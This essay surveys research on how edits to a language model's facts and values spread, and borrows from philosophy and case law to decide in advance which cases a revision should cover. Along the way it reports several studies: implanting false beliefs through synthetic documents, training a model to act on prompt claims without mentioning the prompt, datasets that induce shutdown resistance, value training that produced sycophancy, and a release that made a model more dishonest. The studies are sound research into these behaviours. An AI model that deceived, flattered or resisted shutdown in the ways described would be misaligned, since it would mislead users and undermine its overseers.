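To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things, in which some properties make others more likely. A person's place of education, for example, affects their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on these sentences, and fitted an ideal Bayesian agent to the same data. The agent works out a person's probable job by considering each place $u$ where they might have studied:

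$$p(\text{job})=\sum_u p(\text{job}\mid u)\,p(u).$$

Suppose that 70% of people from an architecture school become architects, compared with 10% from a drama school, and that the agent is 95% sure Ann went to the architecture school rather than the drama school. The probability that she is an architect is then $0.95\times0.7+0.05\times0.1=0.67$. If strong new evidence makes the agent 95% sure that she went to the drama school instead, the probability should fall to $0.05\times0.7+0.95\times0.1=0.13$. A test that required it to fall to zero would therefore be wrong.

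The edited language model stated the new fact correctly every time. But when the edit should also have changed its answer about a related property, such as the person's job, the model was right only 1% of the time.

That comparison may be too harsh. The Bayesian agent infers Ann's job from her education alone, which is reasonable in a world where the researchers made jobs depend on education. The language model had also read sentences that stated her job directly. Without knowing how the researchers had generated those sentences, it would have had some reason to keep believing them. However, no background belief could justify the model's failures of logic. In one example, it learned that a woman had studied at San Salvador University, but did not come to believe the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

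Hase and colleagues give three possible explanations for an edit's failure to generalize. The editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating the many people who wrote its training text instead of holding beliefs of its own. The last possibility would complicate all four causes of narrow spread, since an edit might reach one of the characters a model plays but not the others.

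### How deeply a model holds a belief

A model could pass every test of a new belief's consequences and still give up the belief when first challenged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) therefore measures three aspects of what it calls belief depth: whether a model uses the belief in other contexts, whether the belief survives scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents things it already knows.

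The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by writing a persuasive prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, or training on 40,000 synthetic documents. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how far it spread, they asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether it survived, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should use common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

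Prompting and training on documents both produced broad changes, while AlphaEdit mostly did not. Under pressure, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

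For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the difference may come from the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

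These tests can also lose their value if developers train models to do well on them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears in a special part of its prompt. On questions about causes and rough estimates, it used most kinds of claim nearly as often as models that were each trained on documents about a single claim, but it abandoned the claim more easily when users pushed back. The researchers then rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores, but they warn that it also made the scores harder to trust.

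Durability isn't always a virtue, because a legitimate revision should survive pressure and repetition but give way to a better reason. A model that defends 450°F against a good argument believes it deeply but without good grounds.

### Where the analogy with values fails

Slocum and colleagues did not test moral beliefs, and results about facts may not carry over to them for several reasons.

Most importantly, a value revision should spread differently from an edit to one fact. When Messi changes clubs, other footballers stay where they are. When a model is updated with a new fact about one person, Shi's method even penalizes changes to its beliefs about other people. But when someone condemns dog fighting because of the suffering, that reason should also affect their views about other animals. A value revision is therefore more like learning a general truth, such as that a whole family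 of snakes is venomous.

RippleEdits could take its answers from Wikidata, a public database, and from handwritten rules about families and places. No such database lists which features of a farm defeat a reason about suffering. Values also have weights, so a complete revision can leave a verdict unchanged, whereas an answer naming the new head of state is either right or wrong.

Researchers who edit facts also stipulate the new fact, and count it as a failure if the model rejects it because of what it implies. But a person may properly reconsider a moral reason after seeing its implications. And a model can describe a value accurately without acting on it, like the models that kept endorsing the Charter after they had stopped following it.

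Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for that gap between stated values and action in everyday advice. They gave four models scenarios in which a user wants guidance and asked which of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, the advice should encourage or discourage. The models then gave the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. The immediate advice scored 0.44 to 0.48 for agreement with the stated values, where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3. Reasoning beforehand lowered the score in three of the models and raised it slightly in the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash.

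This may show models failing to apply values they hold, but the measure can't distinguish that from good judgement. If the advice doesn't mention a value, the researchers score it as neutral on that value. So a model that favours security in general, but sensibly leaves it out of advice about a birthday party, would seem to have abandoned it. The result suggests that asking a model to think harder is a less reliable test for values than for facts. When Rakshit and colleagues tried to close the gap, correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning behind it.

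### Compassion that spreads but fades

One experiment on values comes close to the dog-fighting case. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on material about animal welfare. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They scored both on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about matters such as moving urban foxes, spraying crops, and collecting a newly discovered sea creature. An AI judge checked, for example, whether each answer considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful options.

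On questions designed to differ from the training material, the copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40%. Training on documents seems to have spread the change much more broadly, but some of the gap may come from the amount of training data, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from 0.19 million.

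The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the advantage had disappeared. The change was broad but did not last, like the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues induced with prompts, which affected many tasks but gave way when challenged. The unrelated conversations gave the model no reason to care less about foxes, so the decline was value drift by the definitions used here.

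Some of the compassion remained, however. The two scores ended up level partly because the copy trained on questions and answers improved by 11 points. Measuring what remained requires a comparison with a model that never learned about animal welfare. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made one by training on documents about urban density instead. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the urban-density model scored 44.8%.

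The animal-welfare model also showed significantly more compassion towards humans than the urban-density model did, even though the training documents never mentioned people. For instance, it did so when a user complained about a homeless person begging outside their office. The difference persisted after some unrelated fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because the test was short and both models often drifted into nonsense. But if the model had learned that suffering matters, we would expect its compassion to extend to people.

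Other changes fit that reason less well. The animal-welfare model gave significantly less practical advice on ANIMA than the urban-density model. It also seemed to defer less to human users, though the two models did not differ significantly on a standard test of whether models accept correction. Compassion doesn't generally make vague advice better, though it may sometimes justify refusing to help.

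The documents also leave it unclear which reason the model could have learned. They present concern for welfare as something that competent institutions and helpful AI systems naturally have, and that leads to better results, such as higher crop yields, but they never say that anyone ought to care about animals. A model that learned to value welfare for its results would favour the foxes when kindness is efficient, and might abandon them when it is expensive. A model that learned that suffering matters would still count the foxes' suffering against the cheaper plan, even if the cost outweighed it. The researchers could tell these two models apart by asking questions that vary the cost of kindness, both before and after the unrelated training.

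## Stating in advance which cases a reason covers

Questions that vary how much a model must give up to be kind can distinguish two models only if someone has decided beforehand what each answer would mean. Otherwise an observer can wait to see what a model does and then name a reason that fits. For example, if a model spares foxes but not crows, the observer can say that perhaps it learned to care about mammals.

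This works for any pattern of change. With $S$ for spread and $R$ for reach as before, let $F_S$ be a feature that a case has exactly when it belongs to $S$. If $F_S$ was the agent's reason, $R$ is $S$ itself, so

$$S\setminus R=\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad R\setminus S=\varnothing.$$

If $F_S$ is the reason, there is no excess spread and no shortfall, whatever happened. Nobody would seriously offer $F_S$, but more plausible reasons can have the same effect. Suppose the man who turned against dog fighting now also condemns his neighbour for keeping an unlicensed dog, but still tolerates the pig farm. A friend could explain this by saying that he has come to care about responsible dog ownership.

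Each of the three test cases can change or stay the same, so there are eight possible patterns. If the friend names a reason beforehand that settles all three cases, that reason fits only one of them. A reason chosen afterwards can fit whichever pattern occurred, so its fit is no evidence that the man followed it.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman, who devised reflective equilibrium, found the same difficulty in all learning from examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains it with emeralds. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although they imply different colors for an emerald first examined after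 $t$. Predicates that we can properly extend from known cases to new ones, such as "green", are called projectible.

A moral version could define a practice as "gruel" if it either involves dogs and causes suffering, or doesn't involve dogs and breaks the law. If the man has so far judged only practices involving dogs, "it causes suffering" and "it is gruel" fit his verdicts equally well. But the pig farm causes suffering and is legal, so only the first description applies to it.

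Goodman argued that whether a concept's definition mentions a time depends on the language we start from. This was his answer to the proposal that we reject "grue" because its definition mentions one. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before $t$ and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green". Some concepts that mention a time are also acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which can appear in good hypotheses in cosmology.

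Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so Goodman prefers "green" when both fit the evidence. Anyone naming a reason in advance could adopt this as a presumption, which would favour suffering over gruel. But it is only a presumption, because entrenchment depends on which predicates people have used, and "of noble birth" was once well entrenched in judgements about how to treat people.

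Another of Goodman's contrasts gives a more useful test. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men there are third sons, and entering the room would not make anyone a third son. The man who objects to dog fights may have seen them all in the same barn. The barn was not his reason if he would have objected just as much to a fight in a field.

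### Which description of the act counts

Immanuel Kant's best-known moral test faces a similar problem. Kant held that people should act only on maxims, roughly personal policies, that they could will as universal laws. In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that this test is useless until someone says which descriptions of an act are relevant to its maxim. Imperial (2025) stresses in *Rethinking Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* that a single action can be described in various ways. For example, the promoter of a dog fight makes animals injure each other to amuse a crowd, and he also puts on a show to pay his rent. Both descriptions are true, but only the second sounds like a harmless policy for everyone.

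The philosopher Christine Korsgaard reads Kant's formula as testing whether the reasons in a maxim are sufficient for the action. On that reading, the promoter can't pick the most flattering description, because his maxim has to contain the reasons he acts on. If he would stage the fight just as readily with his rent already paid, the rent doesn't belong in his maxim. Checking this, like answering the question about the barn, requires knowing what someone would do in situations that haven't happened, and the promoter may not be honest about that, even with himself.

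### How lawyers find the reason for a decision

In common law systems such as those of England and the United States, judges routinely have to work out which new cases an old decision covers. The binding part of a decision is its *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the disputed point of law. Courts rarely label it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, lawyers construct it from the whole judgment, which typically includes the facts, the legal question, the court's reasoning, its answer, and the outcome for the parties.

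Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away property that he was holding for someone else, and the recipient knows nothing of the wrong. The court may rule that she must return it because she received trust property, transferred in breach of trust, without paying for it. The court also knows that she acted in good faith and that the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property. These facts favour her, but they do not change the result and are not part of the ratio.

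Even the right facts can be described at different levels of generality. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though she had no contract with the company. Ginger beer is a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that can injure people if made carelessly. A later case about shampoo would fit only some of these descriptions. The court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality, but sometimes it doesn't settle which to use.

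Looking only at the material facts and the outcome does not avoid this, though some theorists have hoped it would. The recipient of the trust property who "paid nothing" also paid less than a reasonable price, and less than the trustee could have got on the open market. Without the court's reasoning, nothing determines which of these facts was material. Similarly, someone who knows only that the man condemned the dog fight can't tell which of its features he condemned it for.

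A later court can also distinguish a precedent by adding a condition to its ratio. If another recipient paid nothing but used the property as security for a loan before learning of the breach, the court may let her keep it, because her reliance on the gift is a new consideration. The court cannot distinguish her case by her good faith alone, because the first recipient also acted in good faith, and letting that fact decide the second case would imply that the first decision was wrong.

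The man can apply this restriction to his own excuses. If he says the pig farm is acceptable because it gives the farmer a living, he has to remember that the dog fight also gave its promoter a living. If he says the farm produces food, he has at least named something the dog fight did not do.

Courts must often follow a precedent even if they think it was mistaken, but the man is free to reconsider the dog fight. He can borrow the law's way of working out what a past decision covers without taking on the duty to stand by that decision.

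### Lamond and Horty on what a past decision binds

*Do Precedents Create Rules?* (Lamond, 2005) argues that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. They can depart from it only if the new facts make a better case against the outcome than the old facts did. If the first case involved a trust of jewellery and the second involves a trust of land, and the difference doesn't affect the merits, the court must follow the precedent.

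John Horty turned this idea into a formal "reason model", which *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out. Each relevant fact is a factor that favours one side. A case consists of the facts $X$, the court's stated reason $R$ and the outcome $s$. By deciding the case, the court ranks $R$, and any larger set of factors that includes $R$ and favours the same side, above every opposing reason present in $X$. Later courts must not contradict that ranking.

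Suppose the man condemns the dog fight because of the suffering, and the only thing in its favour was the crowd's pleasure. He has committed himself to

$$\{\text{pleasure}\}<\{\text{suffering}\}.$$

If the village fair holds a pig chase that terrifies the pig and delights the crowd, he must condemn that too. The farm is different because it involves a new factor, the production of food. He may condemn the farm, or he may accept it by adding $\{\text{suffering}\}<\{\text{food}\}$ to his ranking. If he accepts it, he must also accept a farm that causes similar suffering to rabbits for their meat, unless he finds a further reason against it. Each time he distinguishes a case, he takes on another commitment that someone can check.

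Lamond and Horty differ over how much the court's own statement of its reason matters. Horty derives the ranking from the stated reason. Lamond thinks that the substance of the decision binds later courts, whatever words the first court used, and that later courts usually construct the ratio themselves.

This matters when a later court wants to escape a precedent by pointing to a fact of the old case that is missing from the new one, although the first court never relied on it. Lamond counts this as a second common way of distinguishing. Horty regards it as overruling the precedent by implication. The man would be doing it if he announced, after hearing about the pig chase, that the dog fight was wrong because the animals suffered *and* were companions. His ranking would shrink to

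$$\{\text{pleasure}\}<\{\text{suffering, companion}\},$$

which leaves him free to enjoy the chase.

Mullins calls this move restrictive reinterpretation and treats it as a limited form of overruling, since the court must still respect the facts and outcome of the old case. He proves that if courts can use it without restriction, their stated reasons stop constraining anyone. A court could expand the ratio of every precedent to include all the factors that favoured its outcome. A precedent with facts $X$ would then settle a new case $Y$ only if $Y$ is at least as strong:

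$$X^{s}\subseteq Y^{s}\quad\text{and}\quad Y^{\bar s}\subseteq X^{\bar s}.$$

Here $X^s$ contains the factors in $X$ that favour the outcome, and $X^{\bar s}$ contains those against it. For the man, $X^s$ would contain suffering, the betrayal of a companion and illegality. His judgement would extend to other illegal dog fights and almost nothing else.

Using the same reason repeatedly makes this harder. Suppose the man has also condemned a cock fight because of the birds' suffering. Nobody there betrayed a companion, so the narrower reason doesn't cover that case. Mullins is inclined to think that a court could still formally reinterpret one case and leave a related one alone, but would struggle to justify this coherently. So it helps to ask the man to state his reason for several dissimilar cases before any of them becomes inconvenient.

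### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Even when a reason is well stated, it can be unclear whether it covers a particular case. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observes that law has to refer to classes of people, acts and things, and that it works only because the ability to recognise particular instances of them is widespread. Borderline instances are harder to recognise, and Hart calls this uncertainty in general terms "open texture".

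Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. A family car belongs to the core, while a child's toy car is doubtful. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the dispute that followed, in which the American scholar Lon Fuller argued that the wording of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but one would have to know the rule's purpose before deciding whether to keep it out. Bix (1991) notes that Hart also thought rules derived from precedents have a core of plain meaning.

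"Suffering" also has a core and a penumbra. A dog with a torn ear is in the core, and a shrimp that pulls away from heat is probably in the penumbra. Someone who objects to suffering does not yet have a definite view about shrimp, and it would be unfair to mark them wrong whichever view they adopt.

### Sorting cases before the change

These ideas suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to judge how far a change of values should spread:

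1. **State the feature and why it matters.** "It makes an animal suffer, and suffering is bad for whoever suffers." The second half does the work of a court's reasoning. It sets the level of generality, so that the reason covers pigs, and it helps with odd cases like Fuller's truck.
2. **Vary one feature at a time in paired cases.** This tests whether the stated feature is really the one that counts.
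3. **List the known defeaters, with an explanation of each.** A hungry family's need for food can outweigh a pig's suffering. A list that includes "tradition" should explain why tradition did not save the dog fight.
4. **Sort the test cases into covered, not covered and unresolved.** For each unresolved case, write down what would settle it, such as evidence that shrimps feel pain. Then fix the list before anyone makes the argument or trains the model.

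For the man, each pair might consist of an illegal fight between pet dogs and a case that differs from it in one way. The table gives the prediction for each reason he might have had, assuming it was his only reason.

| Change to the dog fight | Suffering | Betrayal of a companion | Illegality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug stops the dogs from feeling pain or distress | objection goes | stays | stays |
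| Captured wild boars replace the pet dogs | stays | objection goes | stays |
| The law permits the fight | stays | stays | objection goes |

Each reason predicts that the objection will disappear in a different row, so three questions can tell the reasons apart. Comparing the original fight with the pig farm would be much less informative, because species, purpose and legality all change at once. Under holism, a feature can matter in one setting and not another, so the pairs are worth repeating elsewhere, for instance on a farm.

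The man's answers to these pairs are evidence about which reason he has. His answers to the separate list of test cases then show whether he applies it. Using the same answers for both purposes would produce a good match even if the man had no stable reason.

### When it is unclear which reason someone has

Often nobody has asked the paired questions, and the observer can only guess what moved the man. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to suffering, 0.3 to the betrayal of a companion and 0.1 to illegality, and assumes that exactly one of these was his reason. The support for extending his judgement to a case $x$ is the sum of the weights of the reasons that cover it:

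$$\text{support}(x)=\sum_{i:\,x\in R_i} w_i.$$

| Case | Suffering (0.6) | Betrayal (0.3) | Illegality (0.1) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally caged pigs | covers | – | – | 0.6 |
| Painless abandonment at a kennel | – | covers | – | 0.3 |
| Unlicensed ownership | – | – | covers | 0.1 |

No case in the table falls under more than one reason, so each sum has a single term. An illegal pig farm would get $0.6+0.1=0.7$, and another illegal fight between pet dogs would get 1.

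The observer needs thresholds to sort the cases. She might count a case as covered at 0.5 or more, not covered at 0.2 or less, and unresolved in between. The pigs are then covered, the abandoned dog is unresolved and the unlicensed dog is not covered. Other thresholds would be equally defensible, as long as she chooses them before she sees the results. Defeaters can change the sorting. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that the production of food defeats a reason about suffering, the support for condemning the farm falls to $0.6\times0.75=0.45$, and the case of the pigs becomes unresolved.

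A support of 0.6 is the observer's probability that the man's reason covers the farm. It does not mean that the farm is probably wrong, or that he should become 60% as opposed to it as he is to dog fighting. If suffering was his reason, his view of the farm should change and his other two views should stay the same. If he instead held all three reasons at once, and the weights measured how much each matters to him, all three views might shift, the one about the farm most and the one about the unlicensed dog least. The observer has to say which way she is using the weights, because a small shift on the unlicensed dog would be right in the second case but excess spread in the first if suffering was his reason.

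Results can also change the weights. Suppose the man comes to condemn painless abandonment. The observer thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if betrayal was his reason and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability that it was his reason rises from 0.3 to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1}\approx0.77.$$

That is a sensible inference about what moved him. But she used his view of abandonment to identify the reason, so she can't also count that view as proof that he followed it. She needs a new case, such as a healthy old horse whose owner sells it to strangers after twenty years.

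### What a partial list can test

The obvious objection is that nobody can list beforehand every case a reason covers. Unforeseen cases will always turn up, and better foresight might not solve the problem. Hart took the idea of open texture from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, interprets open texture as an inherent property of concepts that prevents exhaustive definition even when no unforeseen circumstances arise. Defeaters are no easier to list in full. Competent common lawyers, for example, assume that a precedent is already subject to distinctions the first court never mentioned.

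The objection is correct, but the procedure doesn't need a complete list. A person can be sure about the dog with the torn ear and the unlicensed dog without having a view about shrimps. If the man's judgement changes in a case that everyone had sorted as not covered, that is evidence of excess spread, however incomplete the list is. If it stays the same in a covered case, and nobody can find a defeater, that is evidence of shortfall.

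Unresolved cases make the result less precise without making it useless. Imagine a list of 50 cases that the agent did not already judge correctly:

| Sorted as | Cases | Judgement changed | Judgement stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Not covered | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Unresolved | 10 | 6 | 4 |

If the sorting is right and no defeater explains the three failures, excess spread affects between two and eight of the 50 cases. The upper figure assumes that all six unresolved cases that changed lie outside the reason's reach. By similar reasoning, shortfall affects between three and seven. An evaluator who avoids hard decisions by calling every case unresolved learns almost nothing from the test because the ranges become so wide, which is a good incentive to sort carefully.

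These ranges apply only to the listed cases. People tend to list cases they have already thought of, so they could miss a change in a quite different area. Adding randomly chosen cases on subjects unrelated to animals gives them some chance of noticing it.

If the man accepts one of the covered farms and explains after the test that its pigs have a rare condition that prevents them from feeling pain, he may be right, so the evaluator should check the facts. If he offers a new principle instead, she can ask whether it would also have excused the dog fight and whether it fits his other judgements. She should then add the exception to the list and test it on cases he has not yet seen. Until the exception passes that test, she should keep the original result as a shortfall and note his explanation beside it.

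## Predicting and measuring spread in a trained model

Sorting cases beforehand settles where a change of values ought to spread. Developers would also like to know where it will spread, so they could correct the training data instead of repairing the model afterwards. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt made such predictions about people's political attitudes. For language models, Liu and colleagues use the term "alignment generalization prediction" for predicting, before any training, how teaching a model one value will change how closely it follows other values.

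### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues started with 211 principles that other researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution, and narrowed them down to 66 values that can be tested in a single conversation. One is to give honest feedback on creative work even when the writer is hoping for praise. Existing preference data covered 49 of the 66 well enough for training, so the comparison uses those 49. For each one, they trained one copy of a model with direct preference optimization and another with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic conversations. They did this for four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen, which produced eight tables, each with a row for every trained value and a column for each of the 66 tested values.

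The tests are scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost. One of the two actions is to answer confidently and add that there is no need to ask a local expert. A second model judges how well each reply fits a given value, and the average over all the scenarios involving that value is a score between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be the score for the tested value before training and $a'$ the score afterwards. The generalization score is

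$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

$G$ therefore expresses a gain as a fraction of the distance from the starting value to 1, and a loss as a fraction of the starting value. If a model starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.80, $G=0.20/0.40=0.5$. If it falls to 0.45 instead, $G=-0.15/0.60=-0.25$.

An older version of the score used the first formula for losses too. A model that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would have scored $-0.30/0.05=-6$, and a few such cases could dominate a table. The newer version can't go below −1, but it gives equal gains and losses scores of different sizes. From 0.60, a rise of 0.15 scores 0.375 and a fall of 0.15 scores −0.25. This difference matters little for the ranking of effects. In the table where Liu and colleagues checked it, their score and the plain difference $a'-a$ had a rank correlation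 of 0.97.

The training worked, with average scores on the trained value between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight tables, but it also changed other values a good deal. In the smaller Qwen model trained on preference pairs, the average score on the trained value was 0.33, and the average size of the change on other values, up or down, was 0.18.

The pattern of these side effects depended more on the training method than on the model. Tables from different models trained by the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, while tables from different methods correlated at 0.58 to 0.69. Some of this difference may come from the starting models, since the preference runs started from models that had already learned to hold conversations and the fine-tuning runs started from raw base models. Any difference caused by the method itself would mean that at least one method produced excess spread or shortfall,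 because the reach of a reason doesn't depend on how someone teaches it.

### Persona vectors and gradient directions

To predict the tables, Liu and colleagues tried five ways of representing each value as a vector, or long list of numbers. For each one, they calculated how similar every pair of vectors was and checked whether training on one value had more effect on the values with the most similar vectors.

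The simplest method ran the written descriptions of the values through a standard program that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The similarity of these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual effects, so it was nearly useless for predicting them. The best methods based on a model's internal activity reached 0.45.

One of those methods uses persona vectors. The researchers prompt the base model to write some replies that support a value and others that oppose it. They record the model's internal activity at one layer, average it for each group of replies, and subtract:

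$$p_v=\bar h_{\text{supporting}}-\bar h_{\text{opposing}}.$$

The similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also subtract a persona vector from a model's activity to suppress a trait, or use it to flag individual training examples that are likely to shift the model's character.

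Gradient directions come from similar pairs of replies. For each pair, the researchers calculate what change in the model's activity would improve the training objective, which mostly means making the supporting reply more probable relative to the opposing one. The average over all pairs estimates the direction in which training on a value would push the model, whereas a persona vector describes how the model already represents that value.

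A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so most of the pattern remains unpredicted. Asymmetry in spread explains little of this gap. Training on value A may change value B more than training on B changes A, which a symmetrical measure such as similarity can't capture, but Liu and colleagues estimate that a symmetrical predictor could still reach 0.89.

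Descriptions may predict poorly because they capture a value's topic better than what it recommends. For instance, two of the 66 values mention clarifying questions, but one is to ask necessary ones before starting a task, and the other is to get on with a clear request without asking unnecessary ones. The same text program predicted substantially better when the researchers gave it examples of supporting and opposing replies instead of descriptions, though persona vectors and gradient directions still did better.

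### Did leaving out similar pairs skew the comparison?

The 66 values form 2,145 pairs. Liu and colleagues wrote no scenarios for 116 of these pairs because the two values' descriptions were too similar, which makes a conflict between the values hard to invent. Leaving these pairs out would bias the test against the description-based method if they are the ones that descriptions predict best.

Leaving out the scenarios that set two similarly described values, A and B, against each other probably makes little difference, because the tables still include those pairs. The score for B after training on A comes from scenarios that set B against every other value except A. After quality checks, each value had about 340 scenarios, of which only five or six would have come from any one pair. Scenarios that set A against B would also tend to lower B's score, since training on A favours A over B. Leaving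 them out should slightly raise the scores of pairs with similar descriptions, which if anything helps the description-based method.

It may matter more that the researchers removed near-duplicates by hand when they chose the 66 values. If the list had contained both "honesty" and "truthfulness", even a crude comparison of wording would have predicted that training on one changes the other. The figure of 0.05 therefore applies to a list of fairly distinct values, and descriptions might predict spread better on a more repetitive one.

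### Predicted spread and justified spread

Even a perfect prediction of where a change will spread doesn't settle whether it should spread there. Suppose developers train a model to give honest feedback on creative work because people need an accurate picture of their work to improve it. That reason also applies to telling someone an uncomfortable truth about their business plan, but not to being willing to explore dark themes in fiction, which is another of the 66 values. If the training also made the model more willing to explore dark themes, that would be excess spread even if the persona vectors had predicted it.

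Liu and colleagues did not sort the tested values by whether a reason for the trained value also covers them, so their average side effect of 0.18 mixes proper and improper spread. Their scenarios also set values against each other, so when one value's score rises, another's usually falls. A lower score may only mean that the model now gives more weight to the competing value, as the developers intended.

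A predictor can also succeed by tracking something other than the values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used only the data set to predict how preference training would change an Olmo model's values, with a rank correlation of 0.741. They then found that most of the change was a lower tendency to refuse requests, and concluded that their method was probably detecting the drop in refusals. A model that refuses less will seem to have revised many values, even if nothing in its training gave it a reason to revise them.

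Some predictable side effects are clearly unwelcome. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training models on values such as curiosity, empathy and honesty. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, a variety of beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic. A developer who can now predict this has a reason to change the training data, since an accurate forecast doesn't make the flattery acceptable.

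The opposite inference, that a surprising change is improper, is just as weak, because people are often surprised. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small data sets that look fairly ordinary but induce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. The team showed 64 of the data sets to machine learning researchers and asked them to choose the behaviour each would cause. In 63% of trials, the researchers chose a behaviour that the data set did induce, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A frontier model was right in 86% of trials.

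Chance was so high because many of the data sets induced several behaviours. When only the behaviour that Ye and colleagues had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had searched for data sets with hard-to-predict effects, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict. But they also report a case from practice, in which a data set for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest and Anthropic discovered this only after release.

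### Edit scopes and the classifiers that enforce them

Researchers who edit facts in language models tried early on to specify in advance how far a change should reach. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer it affects. If the edit is that Boris Johnson is prime minister of the United Kingdom, the scope includes the question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" They pay special attention to hard cases near the boundary, both in-scope questions that take some reasoning to connect with the edit and out-of-scope questions that look related but aren't.

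Their system, SERAC, leaves the original model alone and works as follows:

1. It stores each edit as text in a separate memory.
2. When a question arrives, a small model called a scope classifier estimates the probability that it falls within the scope of each stored edit.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, another small model answers in the light of that edit. Otherwise the original model answers as before.

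Mitchell and colleagues scored SERAC on edit success, which is how often in-scope answers are right after the edit, and drawdown, which is how often out-of-scope answers change. On a difficult set of questions, it reached 0.913 for edit success and 0.028 for drawdown, while no other method got above 0.515 for edit success. Most of SERAC's errors came from its classifier, which recognised 98.5% of the easy in-scope questions in that set but 85.5% of the hard ones. In a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly excluded only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims.

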